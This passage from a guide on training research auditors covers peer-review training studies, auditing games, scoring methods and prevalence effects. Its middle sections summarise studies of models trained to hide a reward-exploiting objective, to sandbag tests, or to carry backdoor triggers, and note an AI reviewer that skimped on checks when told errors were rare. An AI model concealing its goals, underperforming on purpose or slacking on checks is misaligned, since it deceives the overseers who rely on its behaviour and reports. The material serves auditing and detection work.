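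Even personal mentoring made no measurable difference to how editors rated reviews. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at a medical journal with some of its best senior reviewers. Each pair reviewed the same three papers, and the new reviewer was supposed to discuss each one with the mentor. Editors gave the 24 mentored reviewers an average score of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for 22 new reviewers without mentors. With so few people, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The scores also reflect how useful editors found the reviews and don't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

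Houry and colleagues suggest that mentoring failed because reviewers got too little feedback, too late, and couldn't quickly try again. The new reviewers contacted their mentors only 2.6 times on average during their first three reviews. The *BMJ* reviewers also had little practice, reviewing three papers over many months. A trainee could review three papers in a day or two and see the answer key after each one. Whether this would work better is unknown, and these trials didn't test it.

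### Novices with a checklist

The best results come from *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 119 people who had never reviewed a medical trial, mostly doctors, checked whether papers left out essential information. They first completed an online module in which they assessed short extracts and received an explanation after each one. Each person then had up to half an hour to check one paper using COBPeer, an online tool that breaks each item into specific points for the reviewer to look for in the paper.

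Pairs of experts provided the answer key, resolving disagreements by discussion. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices with the journals' reviewers, who numbered about 2.5 per paper. The novices caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' reviewers caught 20%. But the novices were also more likely to raise false alarms. They correctly passed 61% of the complete items (their specificity), compared with 77% for the journals' reviewers.

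The usual reviewers criticised 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so their criticism did not indicate that anything was missing. The novices flagged 86% of the incomplete items and 39% of the complete ones, which is far from perfect but much better than chance.

The novices' accuracy varied greatly between items, as these examples show:

| What the novice checked | Incomplete items caught | Complete items correctly passed |
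|---|---|---|
| Registration of the trial | 89% | 95% |
| Method of randomisation | 76% | 85% |
| Who knew which treatment each patient received | 57% | 77% |
| Number of patients at each stage | 92% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 8% |

Registration is easy to check because a paper either gives the details or doesn't. On harms, the novices called almost every paper incomplete, so their verdict was nearly useless despite the 97% detection rate. This may be partly because COBPeer counted an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, whereas the experts were told to flag only omissions that would seriously hinder someone using the results.

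The novices had a much narrower task than the *BMJ* reviewers. They knew which items to check and what each should contain, and they could use the tool during the test. The *BMJ* reviewers had to find errors anywhere in a paper and work out why the errors mattered. The comparison with usual reviewers is also uneven, since those reviewers had many other things to assess and nobody had specifically asked them to check these items.

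The study also can't show how much the novices learned, because they all took the module and used the tool. The tool alone might have produced the same result. Finding out would take at least two more groups, one with only the tool and one with only the module. In the module, the novices got an average of 60% of the answers right, so they had not mastered the task before the test.

Bruce and colleagues offer some further support for giving reviewers a narrow job. In two trials, adding a statistical reviewer improved the final papers. But two trials of checklists found no improvement, so giving reviewers a checklist isn't always enough.

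An organiser could write a similar form for agents' papers. Its items might cover how many seeds the agent used, how it split the data, and whether it gave the baseline the same training budget as the new method. To avoid the problem with harms, trainees should also say for each item whether the omission could change the conclusion. The organiser can separate what trainees learned from the help the form gives by having some of them review their last few papers without it. Trainees can't use a form like this to judge whether the question was worth asking, so that part of the review should stay open-ended, with the experts' ranked criticisms as the answer key.

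## Auditing games in which one team hides a flaw

An auditing game adds an opponent to the planted-bug audit. The hiding team can pick a flaw that it expects these searchers to miss, and can switch to another kind once they have learned to catch the first. The searchers get an open question, such as whether they would rely on a result, and no checklist. They also have more material than they can read, so they must decide together what to look at first and when to drop a lead, which they get little practice at in a ninety-minute audit with a single planted bug.

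The best-known games ask what is wrong with an AI model, not with an experiment, but their rules carry over.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes a game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. The hiding team made up 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. It trained the chatbot on invented documents about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The chatbot also began to exploit the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The team also trained it not to disclose this objective.

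A strict information barrier separated the investigators from the hiding team. The investigators knew nothing about the defect and very little about the training. They had about a day to search freely for worrying behaviour. The organisers would then point out one odd habit, that the model often ended a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The teams had about two more days to explain the habit and list other behaviours with the same cause. They gained a point for each correct item and lost one for each wrong one. To solve the game, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model mistakes and name more than 90% of those mistakes.

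The hiding team had checked beforehand that the game was solvable. In the invented documents, a fictional Oxford study had discovered the mistakes, and when the team asked the model about that study, the model listed all 52 mistakes.

Three of the four teams succeeded:

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Total researcher-hours to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters and training data | Inspected the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
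| 2 | Model's parameters and training data | Catalogued odd behaviour, then inspected internal activity | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but without the main tool for inspecting internal activity | Got the model to reveal keywords, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | At least 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they had received. Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features and shows which training texts activate each one. They began as one team, but one member, working from New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California-based team was awake. The organisers then split the team so that the others could carry on without the answer.

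Team 3 wrote the opening of a private note in which the model plans what not to mention, and had the model complete it hundreds of times. The completions kept referring to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the training data.

Team 4 came close, noticing that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to behave oddly, and it named fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The teams differed in size and background as well as access, so the game can't show how much the data alone helped. Still, the result fits the finding that AI auditors of research packages miss far more when they see only the paper.

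Teams also followed false leads. Two of them looked into why the model gave the year as 2025, which was a harmless side effect of the invented documents. Some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting into its answers. These insertions were among the 52 behaviours, but they contained no coded messages.

After the game, the organisers tested whether a simpler method would have worked. Team 1 had found the documents by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and seeing which features became active. When the organisers used the same sentence to search the training data for texts with a similar meaning, one of the documents ranked 20th. Examining the features was therefore unnecessary for that discovery, although it worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when starting from a recipe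 with misplaced chocolate.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, presents the game as practice, like the Capture the Flag contests in which security experts break into systems built for the purpose. It reports that the game gave the researchers practical experience, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) says that methods from the game informed later audits of production models.

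These results don't show whether the investigators became more skilled, because nobody tested them before and after, and each team played only once. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) later tested auditors with repeated practice and feedback. The auditors did not reliably tell deliberately corrupted research from honest work and did not clearly improve, though many completed only a few audits.

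### A game with harmless decoys

Anthropic's investigators had good reason to think that their model had a defect, so the game could not show whether they would have accused a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that could test this. The searchers received five models and had to decide which ones were sandbagging, meaning that they scored below their real ability on tests. Three of the five were sound. The hiding team could give sound models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages partway through an answer.

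A referee enforced the rules and judged the result. To win, the searchers had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbagging models and at 50% or less for every other model. Their evidence for each accusation also had to score at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. A team would therefore lose if it accused every model or couldn't explain a correct guess.

The searchers had 160 person-hours and classified one model correctly. They wrongly judged all three sound models to be flawed and missed one of the flawed ones. They then had another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. They did badly partly because they used their time poorly. Their best method was to train a model on a correct answer and see how much its score rose, but they never tried it on one of the models or on two of the tests. Later analysis suggests that it would have exposed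 the second flawed model and made them less suspicious of one of the sound ones.

Before the real contest, the teams played an easy trial game of 40 person-hours in which the hiding team made only a token effort. They wanted to test the handover of files and check for gaps in the information barrier. First-time organisers should do the same, because a leak discovered during the real game wastes everybody's work.

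### Material that is open for practice

A group that wants to practise on a model can use an existing one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model from Anthropic's game using the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and released the result with its training data. They did not run a game with it, so nobody knows how hard people would find it to audit. It may be harder than the original if trainees can only talk to it, because two questioning techniques that sometimes worked on Anthropic's model almost never worked on this one. The solution is public, so the model suits only trainees who haven't read about the original game.

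*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers much more variety. It released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Each behaviour comes in four versions that differ in how the model was trained and how firmly it resists admitting to the behaviour. An organiser can therefore start trainees on an easy version and move them to a harder one with a different behaviour. Other versions, based on a smaller model, need less computing power. Trainees shouldn't see the published list of behaviours, because they could then pick from 14 options instead of having to discover the behaviour themselves.

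In a paired-model game, the searchers get two models that perform almost equally well on ordinary tasks. They have to identify which one has a hidden behaviour and describe that behaviour. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) played six rounds of this game in *Who's the Evil Twin?* and released the models and data. The format is good for beginners because they can see what normal behaviour looks like in the other model. But a random guess picks the right model half the time, so the searchers' description of the behaviour matters more than their choice of model.

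These games also used numbered hints. In the first round, one image classifier in each pair had learned to label any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. One hint was that trucks were unusually common in the altered training data. A method that tests how easily tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier picked the altered model 82% of the time without the hint, and every time once the team looked only at trucks. The hint did not help a method that added random noise to the pictures, which scored 58% without it and 54% with it.

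For those who want to see how a game works before organising one, Taylor and colleagues have put a playable demonstration online.

### Evidence that investigators fail to use

An investigator can find the right evidence and still fail to solve a game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested this with AI agents as investigators, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent could chat with a model, usually had one extra tool, and finished with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Agents with chat alone identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Agents with the best tool, which automatically generated many varied texts for the model to continue, identified it in 58.0%.

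Other tools turned up relevant evidence but did not help the agents much. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations. First, agents often left a tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, they never tried it. Second, tools could distract agents. Those that read summaries of another AI's investigation questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Third, agents misread what they found. The summaries accurately described one model as growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but the agents attributed this to sycophancy.

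People may not fail in the same ways or as often, but there is at least one human example. In the UK game, a probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. It also flagged sound ones, and the searchers didn't trust it enough to change their verdict.

The training a person needs next depends on which of these failures occurred. A trainee who never opened the right log needs a better search plan, while one who opened it and saw nothing odd needs to learn what a normal log looks like. Searchers should therefore keep a brief record of what they opened, what they suspected and why they moved on.

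### Rules for a game about experiments

In an adapted version of the format, the hiding team, which needs only two people, prepares three research packages. One or more teams of searchers then have three hours to decide which conclusions they would rely on. A referee from neither side approves the packages and answers questions about the rules. As in a planted-bug audit, the searchers don't know how many packages are clean.

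The referee accepts a flaw only if it meets these conditions:

1. It changes the conclusion. The hiding team shows the referee the result with and without the flaw.
2. The searchers can find it in the files. The hiding team writes down the shortest route to it, naming each file and check, and someone outside the game follows the route in half an hour or less.
3. A research agent could have made the same mistake by accident.
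4. The records are genuine. The logs must come from the run that the paper reports, and the hiding team may not delete or edit them.

The second condition serves the same purpose as asking Anthropic's model about the Oxford study before the game began. The last two keep the game focused on errors that trainees will meet in ordinary work, so it doesn't become a contest in forgery.

Clean packages go through the same checks as in any planted-bug audit. The hiding team may leave harmless oddities in them, such as an abandoned experiment or strange file names, if the referee agrees that they don't affect the conclusion.

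Giving searchers both the sound and flawed versions works less well for experiments than for models. A computer could list every difference between the two packages' files in seconds, so the searchers would find the changed line without having to understand the experiment.

Suppose that in one package an agent reports that a new training method beats the standard one by four points. The logs show that the standard method stopped after a tenth of its planned training, and with full training the gap disappears. The referee could release hints like this:

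| Time | Hint |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | The conclusion depends on the comparison with the standard method |
| 100 minutes | The training logs show whether the comparison was fair |
| 140 minutes | Compare how long each method trained |

Every package needs its own hints, including the clean ones, because otherwise getting a hint would reveal that the package has a flaw. For the same reason, each hint must indicate where to look without implying that something is wrong there. All three hints above would also be true of a sound comparison. Balappanawar and colleagues had trouble standardising their hints across rounds, so the referee should test the new hints on a colleague before using them.

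Searchers can make one accusation per package, at any time, stating where the flaw is and how it affects the conclusion. A correct accusation earns 4 points before the first hint, then 3, 2 and 1 after each successive hint. A wrong one loses as many points as a correct one would have earned, so an accusation is worth making only if it is more likely right than wrong. Waiting can raise a team's expected score. A team that is 60% sure before the first hint can expect 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.8 points from accusing immediately. If another hour and a hint would make it 90% sure, it can expect 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4 points from waiting.

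The hiding team needs a different incentive. If it earned points whenever the searchers failed, it would choose the most obscure flaw the referee would allow. With several teams searching, its score for each flaw can be 4*f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of teams that find the flaw before the last hint. This gives 1 point if half the teams find it and nothing if all or none do. With only one team searching, the hiders can score only if the searchers find the flaw after a hint. These points and timings are untested suggestions, and a trial game will probably show that some need changing.

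The debriefing should take at least half an hour. The searchers first explain their verdicts, using their records. The hiding team then follows its written route through the files and reruns the experiment without the flaw. For each team that missed the flaw, the group works out whether it never opened the right file, opened it but noticed nothing, or noticed something and explained it away. The group should also ask whether an easier check would have worked, as Anthropic's researchers did when they tried an ordinary search.

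### How games go wrong

Searchers may solve the game by guessing the organiser's habits. In Anthropic's game, Team 3 noticed the name "Carlos Mendoza" in one set of training data and searched for it in another. The search turned up an invented document, because the AI that wrote the documents kept reusing the same fictional names. Team 2 used some telltale labels that the organisers had accidentally left in the data. Marks and colleagues think both teams would have succeeded without these clues.

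Even the instructions can contain clues. Team 1's successful sentence echoed the instructions' wording about "potentially concerning" behaviour. In the fourth round of the paired-model games, only the altered model had extra components left over from its training, so the searchers could tell the two models apart without learning what the altered one did wrong.

Changing the hiding team after each game makes it harder for the other teams to learn any one team's habits. The debriefing should establish what first made each auditing team suspicious. If a team noticed an accidental giveaway in how the game was prepared, it may keep its points, but the organiser should fix the giveaway and not count the result as evidence of skill at checking experiments.

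A flaw can also be too obscure for trainees to learn anything from it. Team 4 worked for at least 70 hours without finding the cause, and in the sixth paired-model round the searchers succeeded only with very strong hints. Such results help researchers learn the limits of a method, but a trainee who spends three hours on an impossible search may learn only that checking is hopeless. If no team finds a flaw even after the last hint, the referee should retire the flaw or write better hints.

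The biggest practical drawback is the time the hiding team spends preparing. If two people each spend two eight-hour days on the packages, their 32 hours of work give three teams of three, searching for three hours, 27 hours of practice. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out.

Using the same packages with three separate groups would give 81 hours of practice for the same preparation, as long as the groups don't talk to each other. The hiders may learn something too, since they have to work out which mistakes would change a conclusion and where each would leave traces. Trainees could take turns hiding flaws so that this work also counts as practice, but no study has measured whether hiding flaws makes people better at finding them. A group with little time should probably do ordinary audits most weeks and save a game for when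 its members can reliably find single planted flaws.

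## How to score trainees and tell whether they improve

The organiser needs two figures to score a trainee: the detection rate (the share of flaws the trainee finds) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items the trainee calls flawed). The number of flaws found means little without a count of false alarms, because a trainee who calls every package flawed will catch every flawed one.

### Ability and willingness to raise an alarm

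Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point below which that percentage of a bell curve lies, where the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and, by symmetry, z(20%) is −0.84. A trainee who finds 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 20% of the clean items has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

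d′ is based on a model in which each package arouses some amount of suspicion in the trainee. The amounts for flawed and clean packages form two overlapping bell curves, with a higher average for flawed packages, and d′ is the distance between the curves' centres. The trainee raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the alarm rate for both flawed and clean packages but leaves d′ unchanged. The criterion measures the threshold and equals minus the average of the two rates' z values. A positive criterion means that the trainee is reluctant to raise an alarm.

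These three invented trainees are about equally able:

| Trainee | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to accuse | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Quick to accuse | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The first and last trainees need opposite advice. The first should report more of their suspicions, and the last should test a suspicion before reporting it. Counting only the flaws found would hide this difference and make the last trainee look almost twice as good as the first.

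The same calculation is useful for real results. Chauvin and colleagues gave novices a checklist, and the novices had a d′ of about 1.4 overall but only about 0.5 on reports of harms, where they called almost every paper incomplete.

A rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual fix is to replace 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. For example, a trainee who finds 10 out of 10 flaws gets a rate of 95%.

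A trainee may also call a flawed package flawed for the wrong reason. The organiser should count this as a miss, which makes d′ a little strict, since someone who calls packages flawed at random will usually score below zero. Packages with several flaws are even harder to score. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of a cervical smear on which a specialist correctly marks one abnormal cell, misses another and marks a normal one. Radiology has special methods for such cases, but an organiser can avoid needing them by planting at most one flaw in each package.

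### When flaws are rare

How likely an alarm is to be right depends on prevalence, the share of packages that have a flaw. Suppose the balanced trainee checks 1,000 packages, half of them flawed. The trainee raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 80% of the alarms are right. If only one package in twenty is flawed, the same trainee catches 40 of the 50 flawed packages but wrongly flags 190 of the 950 clean ones. Now only 40 of the 230 alarms are right, about 17%, although the trainee is as good as before.

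Flaws are common in agents' papers today. Of 135 papers, 114 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check. As agents improve, a larger share of the flaws that checkers report will be false alarms, and checkers may also change their behaviour.

Wolfe and colleagues showed such a change in 2005, when they had volunteers search cluttered images, made to resemble baggage X-rays, for particular objects. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

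Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work over many months, where cancer was very rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than double the rate in the half-and-half set, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

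Fewer false alarms together with more misses suggest a higher threshold for reporting errors, not a reduced ability to detect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The smaller studies found the biggest shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, but there is little doubt about the direction.

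The shift was larger when people got feedback after every image. If the feedback is nearly always "correct, nothing there", people learn to expect nothing. This is awkward for exercise designers, because prompt feedback is the main reason to have an exercise.

A search that takes seconds is very different from an audit that takes an hour and a half. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, which might be more or less of a problem in a long, varied task. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in people who check experiments. The nearest evidence comes from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs by looking up figures in company accounts. It checked less when it was told the error rate was lower, and at 2% it looked up nothing in three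 out of four cases.

### Whether practice with many flaws helps

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also raised false alarms.

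Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the idea with people looking for a letter T among Ls. Bursts of practice helped, and so did scattering the practice images through the ordinary ones. False alarms stayed below about 2%, perhaps because a T is hard to mistake once seen. In another of their experiments, people looked for two letters, but the practice images contained only one of them. People then detected that letter more often, but not the other.

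Audits have a serious limit: slipping packages with leaked test data into somebody's work may keep them alert to leaks without helping them notice a broken baseline. Some evidence from medicine also weighs against audits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Practising only on flawed items seems to be a mistake. Madhavan and colleagues trained students to find weapons in images of luggage, with a weapon in 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags, then tested them all on new weapons, present in 20% of the bags. Students who had seen a weapon in every training bag found 72% of the new ones, compared with 56% for those trained at 50%, but they also raised false alarms on 42% of the safe bags, compared with 19%. They had learned to report weapons more often, but were no better at telling dangerous bags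 from safe ones. Their d′, which measures that ability, was 0.78, against 1.02 for the 50% group, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 11 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in ability.

### How many packages should be flawed?

Suppose a share *p* of real packages hold a serious flaw, and missing a flaw does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. Before the trainee looks, the odds that a package is flawed are *p*/(1 − *p*). The evidence multiplies these odds by *L*, which is how many times likelier that evidence would be in a flawed package than in a clean one. Accusing does less harm on average when *k* times the new odds is more than 1, so the trainee should accuse when *L* is above (1 − *p*)/(*kp*).

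Now take a practice set in which a share *q* of the packages is flawed and both kinds of mistake cost one mark. The trainee gets the best score by accusing when *L* is above (1 − *q*)/*q*. The practice set rewards the threshold that suits the real job if the two expressions are equal, which means that

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule gives these mixes:

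| Flawed packages in real work | Flawed packages in practice |
|---|---|
| 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |

So the share of flawed packages in practice should fall as agents improve, but stay well above the share in real work. The rule assumes that trainees adjust fully to the mix they practise on, but the search experiments show only that people adjust in the right direction. The organiser also has to use judgement to choose *k*, and defend that choice.

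If 9% of packages were flawed, a trainee would see only about two flawed ones in twenty, too few to learn much from. When Madhavan and colleagues gave every group the same number of weapons to practise on, the groups found similar shares of the new weapons, so the number of examples seems to matter as well as the mix. An organiser could start with about half of the packages flawed and move to the calculated share in the last few sessions. Trainees can also learn from the clean packages. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* found that novices could learn to search bags effectively by studying only safe objects, and knowing what a healthy training log looks like helps a trainee in a similar way.

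The flaws should change too, because better agents will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), people reviewed pairs of faces that an algorithm had wrongly matched. The strictest setting produced fewer wrong matches, but reviewers' detection of the remaining ones fell by more than half. An organiser who keeps using last year's flaws will overestimate how well trainees can check current agents.

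### How many packages does a score need?

Suppose a trainee finds 6 of 20 planted flaws, or 30%. This is a realistic starting score, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 12% to 54%. If the trainee finds 10 of the next 20, the new interval is 27% to 73%. The two intervals overlap so much that the trainee may have improved a great deal or not at all.

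The same problem affects d′. With 20 flawed and 20 clean packages, the balanced trainee's 1.68 has an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.6.

To find out how many flaws would be enough, the organiser first decides what improvement would matter. Say it is a rise from 30% to 50%. The organiser also wants 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, the test will give a statistically significant result four times in five. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with an average rate of 40%, gives

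*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

That is 93 flaws in each condition, such as 93 before the course and 93 after. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356 per condition. At 90 minutes a package, 93 flaws would take one person 140 hours, not counting clean items. In practice, only a group's combined results can show whether a course works. An individual's score is useful mainly for deciding what that person should practise next.

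The figure of 93 is also right only if the results are independent, meaning that whether a trainee finds one flaw doesn't predict whether they will find another. This is rarely true, because some trainees are better than others. If each trainee looks for *m* flaws, and results from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the organiser should multiply the required number of flaws by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten flaws each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each condition needs 177 flaws, or 18 trainees.

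If all the trainees check the same two packages, the organiser will learn a lot about the flaws in those two but very little about flaws in general, however many trainees take part.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Planted flaws can also help estimate the number of natural ones, a method that software testers took up in the 1970s. Suppose a group audits a batch of packages with 20 planted flaws and finds 12 (60%) of them, along with 9 natural flaws that the organiser confirms. If the group also found 60% of the natural flaws, the batch had 9/0.6 = 15 natural flaws, and 6 are still in the files.

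The estimate is accurate only if natural and planted flaws are equally easy to find. It is too low when natural flaws are harder to find and too high when they are easier. For example, if the natural flaws were harder and the group found only 30% of them, there were 30 in all, and 21 remain. The studies that have compared the two kinds reached different conclusions about which is harder to find, so an organiser can't assume that the estimate will always be too low or always too high.

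Chance adds more uncertainty. Finding 12 of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 36% to 81%, and that range alone would put the total between 11 and 25.

The estimate of 15 natural flaws assumes that the group found natural and planted flaws at the same rate, so it can't be used to test whether the group's skill carried over from planted flaws to natural ones. Dividing the 9 natural flaws found by 15 only returns the 60% used to calculate the 15. To measure detection of natural flaws, the organiser needs a list that doesn't depend on the trainees, such as the errors that several experienced people found by checking and rerunning the same packages.

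### Scoring stated probabilities

Trainees also say how sure they are, and the Brier score measures the accuracy of those estimates. A trainee who is "80% sure it's sound" has stated a 20% chance of a flaw. Each package's score is the squared difference between the stated chance of a flaw and the outcome, which is 1 if the package was flawed and 0 if it was clean. The Brier score is the average over all packages. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

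Here are two invented trainees who both get three verdicts out of four right:

| Package | Trainee A's stated chance of a flaw | A's squared error | Trainee B's stated chance of a flaw | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Clean | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Flawed | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Clean | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | 0.13 | | 0.23 |

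Both trainees missed the flaw in the third package, but B was nearly certain there wasn't one, and that single mistake left B with a score hardly better than they would have got by saying 50% every time.

Trainees can't improve their expected score, where lower is better, by exaggerating their confidence. A trainee who believes there is a 70% chance of a flaw and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they report 100% instead, they can expect 0.30.

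A low score doesn't always show skill. When one package in twenty is flawed, a person who reads nothing and always says 5% will score about 0.05. The organiser should compare each trainee's score with the score from this strategy, which is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of flawed packages in the set. Four packages are far too few to judge anyone's confidence. With several dozen, the organiser can check whether roughly four in five of the packages a trainee rated at about 80% were flawed.

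### A fair test of a course

Trainees may do better at the end of a course because they have become familiar with the form, because the second set of packages was easier, or because they would have improved over those months anyway. A control group accounts for all three possibilities, provided that trainees are randomly assigned to take the course or not and both groups take the same tests.

The control group's task during the study depends on what the organiser wants to find out. If the organiser wants to know whether the course works better than ordinary experience, the control group should spend the same number of hours on its usual research. If the question is whether feedback matters, the control group should check the same practice packages without seeing the answer keys. In both cases, its members can take the full course after the study.

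Each trainee's final test could have twelve packages that neither group has seen:

- two with kinds of planted flaw that the course taught, in new experiments
- two with kinds of planted flaw that the course never mentioned
- two with natural flaws that experienced checkers have confirmed
- six clean packages, some with impressive results and some with dull ones

The first pair shows whether trainees learned what the course taught. The other flawed packages test transfer, which matters more because nobody can list in advance every mistake that future agents will make. If the course group improves only on the first pair, it has learned only to spot the specific mistakes it was taught. The clean packages show whether the group has merely become more likely to flag any package. If so, its detection and false-alarm rates will rise together and d′ will barely change.

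The organiser should prepare ten or more packages of each kind and give different trainees different ones, so that the result doesn't depend on two unusual packages. Markers shouldn't know who took the course. Before the first test, the organiser should write down which comparison will decide whether the course worked. Otherwise, with three kinds of flaw, two rates, d′ and the Brier score to choose from, at least one comparison will probably show an improvement by chance.

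Both groups take a second test six months later, again with new packages, because a gain can fade, as it seems to have done in the *BMJ* trial of reviewer training. Some people will have left by then. If more have left one group than the other, the groups may no longer be alike, and the organiser should report how those who left scored on the first test.

Such a study would need about 50 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on any one kind of flaw, with two flaws of each kind per trainee. If a package takes an hour, the two tests would take 24 hours per person, or about 2,400 hours altogether. Few organisations have 100 trainees to spare, but several could share one set of packages and combine their results, as long as each assigns its own trainees at random.

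## What to practise when AI checkers find most planted errors

A trainee who finds half of the planted flaws in a set of research packages has done well by human standards. But in July 2026, an AI checker found 99% of the errors in a benchmark of economics papers, so organisers have to decide which parts of checking are still worth teaching.

### Where the 99% comes from

Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Paying people to review them all would have cost too much. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures whether AI checkers could review them instead.

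The benchmark draws its errors from a codebook called the Classification of Research Errors and Defects, or CRED. For example, a paper might claim that it used data from the US Census Bureau and a standard regression method, and that it found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each part of that claim is either true or false, so a good checker should catch any part that is false. The benchmark gives checkers papers that contain known errors from the codebook and measures recall, or the detection rate. Each paper in the main test has one error. Smaller tests use papers with two errors, or run the same checker several times to see whether its findings are stable.

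In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, found around 30% of planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The price of the cheapest checker that finds half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies only to papers with a single error. Agents' papers usually have more, and recall falls when they do. The benchmark also covers only errors listed in its codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. The checkers' stated confidence is too poorly calibrated to show which papers a person can safely skip.

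Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a checker's precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, also matters. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an expert's help, but they did so for Codex 5.5 high, an earlier model that had the best recall when they chose it, so the 99% recall has no matching precision figure.

### How checkers do on other material

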